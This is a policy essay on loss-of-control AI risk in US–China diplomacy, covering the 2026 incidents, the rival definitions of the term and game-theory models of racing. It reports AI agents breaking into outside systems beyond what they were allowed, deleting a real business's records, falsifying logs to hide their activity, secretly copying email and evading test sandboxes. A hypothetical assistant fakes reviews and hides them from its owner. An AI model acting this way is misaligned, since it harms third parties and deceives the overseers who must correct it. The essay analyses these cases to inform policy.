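# Loss-of-control risk as a shared interest in US–China AI talks

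## Why two AI rivals discuss a danger they might share

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and are competing for first place. Since 2023, their governments and scientists have also met to discuss its risks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and in September they agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warning the other government of a serious AI incident. Much of the case for these talks rests on the danger of loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, though people in the two countries do not always mean the same thing by the phrase.

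The claim is that even rivals who distrust each other have a reason to talk, because an AI system nobody controls could break into computer networks or damage infrastructure abroad as easily as at home. No government could deter it or bargain with it as governments do with each other. A country might supervise its own laboratories perfectly and still suffer from an accident in its rival's.

People on both sides have made this case. Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that AI risks "do not stop at national borders." Jake Sullivan (2026), formerly President Joe Biden's national security adviser, argued in January in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the grave risks. In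 May, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* about a trip to China that they had devoted to loss of control. They told their hosts that AI presents risks that neither country can manage alone, and that making common cause on them "is not a concession."

Beijing could have reason to discuss loss of control with Washington even without goodwill between them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, bases this argument on Beijing's interests. The Communist Party's first priority is to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country would threaten that. The Party probably believes that it has its own laboratories under control, so it would see a greater risk in an American company rushing out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, Beijing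 needs to know what Washington is doing about that risk. This is an inference about what Chinese leaders think, and the evidence for it is mixed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, China's spy chief warned in September that runaway AI capabilities could threaten Party control. But Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, found that the spy chief's essay that month put deepfakes and influence operations first and did not mention human extinction.

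A more modest version of the claim requires only that an AI system do something that looks hostile at a bad moment, even if it does not escape for good. Xiao points out that when trust is low, a government may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and may retaliate against an accident. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason for the dialogue, saying it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

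How strongly either government feels any of this may depend on its position in the race. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said after the September summit that the United States still has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the US broadcaster VOA. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter). Xiao saw shock in Silicon Valley at how near it came to the most capable American models of the day.

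Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, grants that China's Communist Party would not welcome an uncontrollable AI. But he told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees the danger as a matter for international negotiation, particularly when it sees itself at a disadvantage.

If engineers removed the danger of uncontrolled AI, it would no longer be an argument for talks between the rivals. Each country would then have powerful systems that did what they were told, and would face a rival with the same. Some dangers would still cross borders. A speaker quoted in China Daily says that AI-assisted cyberattacks, fraud and biological risks "do not respect borders", and a criminal can cause all of these with a system that works exactly as its user wishes.

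### An assistant that misbehaves and one that obeys

Suppose a bakery owner wants happier customers, so she hands her online business to an AI assistant and asks it to raise her customer rating. The assistant discovers that false reviews raise the rating fastest, so it writes hundreds of them and keeps them out of its reports to her. This is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues ends its developers or operators did not intend. If she can still switch the assistant off, she has not lost control of it. She has lost control if she tells it to stop and it carries on.

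The opposite of this failure is intent alignment, where an AI system tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good. The term comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His paper *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* compares an aligned system to a human assistant trying as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. An assistant that orders the wrong flour in an honest attempt to help is still intent aligned, because the definition concerns what the system is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the stereotypical bad case as a system at cross purposes with humanity as a whole, such as one that wants a great many paperclips when people want human flourishing.

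Now a second bakery opens across the street, and the owner tells her assistant to flood it with false orders. The assistant does so accurately and stops when she tells it to. She has controllable AI, which reliably obeys whoever runs it (in the US–China case, a state or a company) and which its owner can therefore use against a rival. For the baker across the street, this assistant is worse than the one that faked the reviews, because it is competently working against him and he can't hope that she will notice a fault and repair it.

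Intent alignment and controllability overlap, but intent alignment concerns what a system tries to do, while controllability concerns whether its operator's orders reliably take effect. A company might partly achieve controllability through monitoring and restricted access, even if it does not fully trust the system's aims. The two bakers would both welcome a rule against assistants that run out of control in the street's payment system, but neither gains anything if the other's assistant becomes more obedient.

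The same difficulty affects an existing proposal from the Center for American Progress, which wants both governments to commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that such techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, and that Washington might want to publish some of them even if Beijing did not, since Chinese developers would then be less likely to lose control of their own models. This is sound protection against accidents. But a method that makes a rival's system follow orders also makes it a more dependable weapon, and a military has good reason not to plan around a system it can't trust to obey. Whether sharing is wise therefore depends on whether a government is more afraid that its rival will lose control of an AI system or that the rival will have a reliable one to use as a weapon.

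### Who speaks for each country

Track 1 talks are talks between governments. The Treasury has led for the United States. Bessent headed the delegation for the AI talks planned for September 2026 and has since spoken publicly about the purpose of the dialogue. No single Chinese official has been as visible. The foreign ministry published China's account of what the two presidents agreed. Officials discussed AI as part of trade diplomacy. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two countries' economic and trade teams took up the subject during their September consultations. The Center for American Progress describes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that many observers read as setting out Chinese conditions for the talks, including a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. Xiao, writing in early September,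 complained that Beijing had not yet publicly stated a clear agenda, which left Washington to shape most of the proposed topics.

The people who discuss shared danger are often the people who manage the rivalry. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside him, and their agencies had helped draft the newest restrictions on China's access to AI technology, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Afterwards, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent spoke of keeping humans involved in military decisions, and the official news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control". Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

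Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings of scientists, scholars and former officials who have no power to commit anyone. The trip that Steven Kelly and two colleagues made in April 2026 is typical. They went as researchers and practitioners, spoke at forums at Fudan University in Shanghai and in Beijing, and held side meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Two of the three had worked on technology policy in the US government, Kelly on the National Security Council staff and Mark Beall at the Pentagon. Xiao's institution is among the Chinese participants in such exchanges. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* lists their topics as loss of control, AI-enabled cyber and biological threats, the clarification of terms, and confidence-building measures.

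These meetings matter because of what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups have most of the knowledge about frontier risks, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. Xiao adds that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become harder, and that some may fear that merely taking part could make later travel difficult.

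### The incidents of 2026

The two governments agreed to talk in May, two months before the events that made loss of control concrete for many officials. Those events therefore cannot explain the agreement, though they did change what there was to discuss.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their cybersecurity skills. About 700 of them took part, according to the Los Angeles Times. In a report quoted in the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. The Los Angeles Times says that OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, while the Hindustan Times says that OpenAI noticed suspicious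 activity inside its own systems on 19 July. Either way, the break-in was over before OpenAI understood it. Xiao notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the incident.

This was misalignment by the definitions above, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into another company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and counts it among "significant loss of control events" already under way. That seems fair for the days when the agents were acting and their operator could not direct them. But people regained control, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe that would threaten both the United States and China.

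Anthropic, OpenAI's main American competitor, made its own disclosure on 30 July. By September it had reported four incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests that should have had no connection to the internet. In one case a model mistook a real business for the fictional target of its exercise and deleted records there. Both companies paused training of new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress.

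OpenAI paused training for a second time in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites over the summer had exceeded their instructions. OpenAI instead attributed the pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its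 production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

The case that best supports the claim about borders drew less attention than the Hugging Face one. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal, and the news broke on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. In *US v China*, Alpert saw this as the first sign that AI systems could commit hostile acts without a political decision. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an order from Washington, but a Chinese ministry that found the same agent in its own systems might have suspected one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear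 how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

It is harder to say how common these events are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. These figures depend on what gets reported, and the publicity around Hugging Face probably prompted more reports.

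Most of the well-known cases are American, but some are Chinese. Researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted unauthorised behaviour in December 2025, including attempts to mine cryptocurrency. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites the American firm Frontier Security as saying that Kimi K3 got around a restriction during a security test. Some in the Chinese industry still regard the problem as one for whoever is ahead in AI. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and suggested that its developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel it too. A country that reasons this way will try to catch up before it discusses the danger, even if it shares that danger.

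## What each side means by loss of control

The US and Chinese governments can both say they fear loss of control and still fear different things. The Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), joins the characters for "lose" and "control". Like the English phrase, it doesn't specify who loses control or of what, and people on both sides interpret it differently. Four senses come up repeatedly in and around the talks.

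### Four senses of one phrase

Loss of control in the runaway sense means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot stop or correct it. Misalignment alone is not enough. AI safety researchers usually use the term this way, and so do some Chinese officials. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get out of their test environments and attack real systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports a starker warning in mid-November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers, however, take the journal's term to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

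In the delegation sense, people hand a machine a decision that a person ought to make, especially a decision to use force. A missile battery that picks its own targets fits this sense even if it works as designed and an officer can still switch it off, because the officer no longer chooses the targets. This sense is common in military and diplomatic language, often alongside the runaway sense. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements published by the American AI safety institute MIRI, includes a Chinese appeal to prevent both "risks beyond human control" and "autonomous machine killing". Li Yan, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, also lists both, using *shikong* once for large models and again for military applications. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think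 tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

People can also come close to delegating a decision without noticing. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) retold a CNN story about US forces on patrol at sea. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and the forces were preparing to board when an officer looked more closely and found that AI had helped to write the analyst's report. In CCTV's Chinese rendering, the CNN correspondent feared that the situation might become *shikong*, even though the chatbot had not escaped anyone's control.

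In the proliferation sense, loss of control means that a state cannot keep a dangerous capability away from criminals or terrorists, though they may still control it themselves. The US Treasury began with this concern. After the May summit, Bessent said that the talks would look for best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Semafor reported. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a worry of both governments. Preventing such misuse is a different task from keeping a model obedient, but when Bessent returned to the subject in August, the Center for American Progress thought he might be starting to approach the danger of rogue AI indirectly.

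In the political sense, loss of control means that a ruling party loses its hold on what the public sees, believes or does because of AI. The cause could be a runaway system, a foreign intelligence service or a student with a deepfake program, since this sense is defined by the consequence. The September essay by China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, fits this sense. His worries included convincing deepfake videos of senior officials, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The political sense has no close American counterpart, since no US party claims a permanent right to govern.

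Only the political sense of loss of control, meaning unrest, is mainly a Chinese concern. Chinese regulators also write in some detail about runaway systems, and the American who leads the talks first described their purpose as keeping models from non-state actors. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how they frame and rank them.

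### Two glossary entries for the same term

The best evidence of what specialists mean comes from a pair of glossaries. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, known as CISS, have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. They decided that American and Chinese experts should each define the same terms, so that each side could see what the other meant. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms and each side defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

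Brookings (2024) added "loss of control" to the American glossary later, on 20 January 2026, the same day Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) appeared. Neither definition binds a government.

The American entry is a single sentence. It describes a context in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system", and gives the system's misalignment as one possible reason. The Chinese entry, by the military law scholar Li Qiang (not China's premier of the same name), runs to several pages. Li acknowledges that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI, so he starts from the ordinary meaning of control. In that sense, control can be lost when a thing fails to follow established rules or human intentions, or when humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. His proposed definition includes both possibilities,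 joined by "or".

That "or" makes the Chinese definition much wider. Under it, a system that "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" is already out of control, even if someone can switch it off immediately. The baker's assistant would meet this definition once it wrote a false review. For the American experts, misalignment may lead to loss of control, but control is lost only when people can no longer direct or oversee the system. Their wording is also flawed, because "unable to direct or oversee" most naturally means unable to do either. This would exclude a system that its operators can watch but not steer, which is surely not what the experts intended.

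| Point of comparison | Brookings | Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|
| Core test | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system departs from human-intended objectives, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Misalignment | A possible cause | Enough by itself |
| Other causes or signs | Deception, self-improvement, self-replication | Poor management of resources, "evolutionary drift", self-replication, self-awareness |
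| Weapons knowledge reaching terrorists | No mention | A form of loss of control |
| Remedies | None | Testing, emergency response, limits on use, filters on what goes into and comes out of a model |

The weapons row extends the definition of loss of control from runaway systems to proliferation. Li takes it from a Chinese government framework, which warns that training data include basic theory about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremists could use a model to acquire it. In the Chinese text, this happens if nobody manages the knowledge effectively. The official English version reverses the condition by translating it as "without insufficient management".

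The American experts put the other senses under separate headings. "Meaningful human control" requires, among other things, that people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Another entry defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which may arise from a technical failure that no government can contain, or from the use of military AI that leaves governments unsure whether the other side meant to escalate. In the second case, the AI may work as designed while no one can control the crisis, much as in CCTV's Chinese rendering. The two groups of experts thus worry about many of the same things, but the Chinese definition of "loss of control" covers several of them and the American definition covers only one.

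English usage is also still unsettled. *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) examines what the phrase means and how one has control in the first place.

### The words in official texts

Li drew much of his material from the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cyberspace regulator oversaw. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the first edition, published in September 2024, included a scenario in which a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second edition, published in September 2025, added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the start of this sequence. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website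 later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

This scenario is far narrower than Li's definition. A system could resist its operators without being self-aware, and most of the unauthorised behaviour of 2026 did not resemble a contest with humanity for control. But the same framework also covers weapons knowledge reaching people who would misuse it, so it uses the same vocabulary for an extreme runaway event and a fairly ordinary problem of misuse.

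A Chinese policy from May 2026 treats loss of control more as an engineering problem. According to Outlook India, the cyberspace regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry jointly named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. The policy also asks that users be told about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. It therefore covers both runaway agents and the delegation of decisions to AI.

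The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Brookings quotes, addresses only delegation. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not necessarily require a person to approve every strike. The glossary takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the same directive, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate it. The directive and the Chinese framework are therefore not directly comparable as American and Chinese views of loss of control, because the directive sets rules for officers, while the framework forecasts what machines might do.

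### Sorting four hard cases

The Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control in the runaway sense, at least for the days before people regained control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, an example of the deception that the American experts name. The break-in also meets both halves of Li's definition, but it fits the framework's scenario poorly because the agents were trying to solve a test, not to take power from people.

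Who had control also affects who is to blame. Li's entry for Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also organises or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the act in question. If OpenAI is treated as the state and its agents as the armed group, OpenAI arguably had overall control, since it built the agents and set their task, but not effective control, since nobody ordered the attack. A government that reports an accident by saying "we lost control" may therefore seem to be disclaiming responsibility, and a rival that prefers the overall-control test need not accept the excuse.

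A pledge that humans will decide on any nuclear launch, such as the one the two countries' presidents made in 2024, is about not delegating that decision to machines. A computer that launched missiles exactly when its programmers intended would break it. If a runaway agent instead fed false radar data to a general and he ordered a launch because of it, the outcome would be as bad, but the pledge would not be broken.

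The main problem with a dangerous open-weight model is proliferation. Once a company publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, it cannot recall the copies, although each copy may do exactly what its user asks. Li's core definition handles this case poorly because it does not specify whose objectives count, and a terrorist's objectives are also "human-intended". His clause on weapons knowledge covers it, but the American entry does not. Proliferation and loss of control can also overlap, since an open-weight model might obey a criminal on one occasion and ignore its operator on another. According to The Straits Times, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute in August.

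The hardest case for an American reader is a chatbot that spreads banned political content. If a user in China asks about a forbidden subject and gets an accurate answer, most Americans would say that the chatbot had worked. For the Party, it would be a political loss of control, small in scale unless millions of people saw the answer. Li's entry suggests a similar view, since its measures against loss of control include filters that keep a model's output controllable and compliant. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, writes that the Party's control of information is already embedded in Chinese models and can spread abroad with them. US officials could well worry more about a chatbot that follows the Party's rules than about one that breaks them.

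### How two governments can agree on one sentence

Both governments could agree that "AI must remain under human control" and still disagree about what it requires of them. In the runaway sense, companies would have to test their models and be able to shut them down. In the delegation sense, armed forces would have to keep officers in charge of certain decisions, but laboratories could carry on as before. A government worried about proliferation would restrict who may obtain a model. A party worried about its own authority might think it was already complying by censoring chatbots.

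The two sides can read the sentence differently in good faith because it does not specify the human, the system or the decision. Officials fill those gaps from their own work, and they have some incentive to choose the reading that requires least of them. Beijing could endorse human control without limiting the open-weight models that its companies publish, and Washington could do so while its laboratories train ever more capable systems as fast as they can. One way to test whether they agree is to ask each side for an event that would break the promise. If one describes an agent loose in a power grid and the other a flood of false videos, they have not agreed on which danger the sentence covers.

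Some uses of the phrase are loose enough to fit almost any sense. The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, argued in September that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. American writers also mix the senses. The Center for American Progress lists crippling cyberattacks and individuals better able to make chemical or biological weapons among the possible results of losing control. It cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as observing that the Chinese have many definitions of the term, and adds that a government that wants to avoid agreement can always find a way to dispute a definition.

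The two governments use different names for the technology. Trump signed an order on 29 September requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CCTV News reported. He had already written that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept saying "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. An American message about a "super intelligence incident" could now refer to a faulty customer service bot, and the recipient in Beijing would need to know that.

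Vague wording lets leaders announce something before their experts have settled the details, and it lets specialists with different worries keep meeting. But it causes problems when somebody has to act on it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the incident channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's. Neither description would obviously cover the false videos of Chinese leaders that worry Chen.

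The meaning people give "loss of control" also affects which older institutions they want to copy. The pathogen comparison in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) suits an escaped agent or a model that spreads from one user to the next, but it helps little with a decision about launching missiles.

### A proposal for common terms

A Chinese proposal addresses this gap. On 28 September 2026, three days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Liu Chong of CICIR published an article on how the dialogue should begin. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, Liu thinks AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe systems. He wants the two countries to track how risks change and match each level of risk with a level of response. To do that, they need terms that governments, companies and researchers in both countries understand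 in the same way.

Liu names three questions the common terms should settle: how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. All three mainly concern the runaway sense, which is notable in a proposal from a think tank tied to Chen's ministry. Neither country would have to adopt the other's industrial policy or share its model parameters. Choi reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* that Liu wants a minimum of joint risk management that would survive even if technological competition worsened.

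A fixed line can quickly become outdated. A rule that no agent may work unsupervised for more than a day, for example, could look strict one year and absurd the next. But everyone can see when somebody crosses a fixed line. On a sliding scale, each government might decide that its own model had not yet reached the next level, and it would be under most pressure to do so when it was behind in the race. Liu's approach would therefore need agreed measurements and some way to check them. Otherwise, the two sides would share the same terms but could still disagree about how to apply them.

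Liu's proposal is not neutral either, because it would put the first burden on the American side. He says that most leading American models are closed to outsiders and that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, which follows from his premise. Li Yan, his colleague at CICIR, has written in favour of "red lines", but she disagrees with Liu less than it appears. She wants red lines to limit how fiercely countries compete, while Liu is talking about the safety of AI systems.

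The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", which the two governments could widen later. An essay from Tsinghua CISS argues that a consensus on one framework for governing AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary", and that countries should try different models of governance and learn from the results. That may be right for most AI policy, where China and the United States can live with different rules. It is less convincing for an incident channel, because the official who answers a call has to know right away whether the caller is reporting an AI system that disobeyed instructions or a person who misused one.

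## When a common danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate

Common terms would help the two governments only if both wanted to avoid what the terms describe. Early in the Cold War, arms control theorists explained how enemies could want the same thing without trusting each other. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Two enemies both lose from a war that neither wanted, so they can work together to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for, even while they keep preparing for it. *The Future of Arms Control* makes the same argument in game-theory terms, where one side's loss need not be the other's gain.

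In a preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar who had always known that enemies could have common interests, but had assumed that these were separate from what they fought over. Schelling thought the common interests and the conflict were parts of one structure. AI is a good example, because the training run that puts a country ahead may also produce a system that no one can control.

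In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) distinguished two reasons why self-interested states might prefer to decide jointly. In a dilemma of common interests, both states want an outcome they can't reach by acting alone, because each would gain by cheating, so they need an agreement with monitoring. In a dilemma of common aversions, they agree only on an outcome to avoid, like two drivers trying not to crash on a narrow road. Once the drivers settle which side each will take, neither gains by switching, so the agreement enforces itself. Loss of control sounds like a common aversion, but whether it works like one depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a country would gain by racing.

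### Four conditions

A shared danger is an outcome that would harm both rivals and that neither can reliably prevent alone. It gives them a reason to cooperate if both believe this and each knows that the other believes it.

An AI agent that spread through hospital networks could harm people in both countries, whereas a chatbot that breaks China's censorship rules does no harm in the United States. Even when a danger is shared, the two countries would not need to cooperate if each could protect itself. If American network defences could stop any agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, Washington would have little reason to ask how Chinese laboratories were run.

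Governments will not change policy over a danger that only their scientists take seriously. Even if both governments fear losing control of AI, each may dismiss the other's warnings as propaganda, expect its rival to press ahead, and so press ahead itself. Talks could help without any new science by showing each government that the other shares its fear.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI long before governments discussed it. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), he considered how machines of human-level intelligence differ from nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that developing advanced AI might itself cause a catastrophe, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly if somebody uses them.

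The Manhattan Project came close to forcing leaders to decide whether to give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global accident. Its scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. A more formal analysis confirmed this only after the tests. History therefore offers little evidence of what leaders would choose.

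Shulman and Armstrong expected an AI accident to threaten everyone, while most of the benefits would go to whoever was first. If AI greatly sped up its own development, a lead of a few months could put a country several generations of technology ahead. They concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if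 a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, reducing its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the reduction makes those wins riskier. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. For two teams with μ = 1 and maximum enmity, safety is one half and disaster has a 50% chance. If enmity falls by half, both teams choose complete safety.

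The most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises to about 67% if the same two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This result is about sharing information on capability. The teams already know how much risk they add by cutting safety, so it isn't an argument against sharing evidence about risk.

### A worked example

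In a simpler game, each country decides whether to race at all. Suppose AI is perfectly controllable and the numbers below show how much each country values each outcome, with the United States first in each pair.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

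Now suppose that if either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that replaces both countries' payoffs with −20. A country that races alone can expect 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p. Once p passes 8%, this is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

But if the rival is racing anyway, a country that restrains can expect −20p, while one that races can expect 1 − 21p. Racing is better by 1 − p, however likely the catastrophe is. The game is now a stag hunt. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, and who each go off after a hare if they doubt the others. At a risk of 10%, the payoffs are:

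| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 2.5 |
| United States races | 2.5, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In this example, the same race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on p.

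In a stag hunt, each country still needs some confidence that its rival will show restraint, but it needs less as the danger grows. At a 10% risk, restraint is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is more than about 64% likely to show restraint too. At a 20% risk, that threshold falls to about 21%.

Several published models find a similar change. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied a race to AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. They compared the expected gain from accelerating alone with the shared harm from an accelerated AI. If accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, and first place is worth 8 more than second, the gain is 2. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 2. Above 2, it becomes a coordination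 game, in which mutual restraint is also stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race also makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. They call this a trust dilemma.

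The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that how bad it is to lose the race has no effect on the risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt. It is answering the common objection that losing would be unbearable, and quotes a version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because a country could race ahead so easily. In the worked example, if the country that restrains alone gets −10 instead of 0, the threshold stays at 8%, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares winning with restraint and catastrophe, not with defeat. But at a 10% risk, the confidence it needs in its rival rises from 64% to 95%, which makes cooperation much harder to start, though not irrational.

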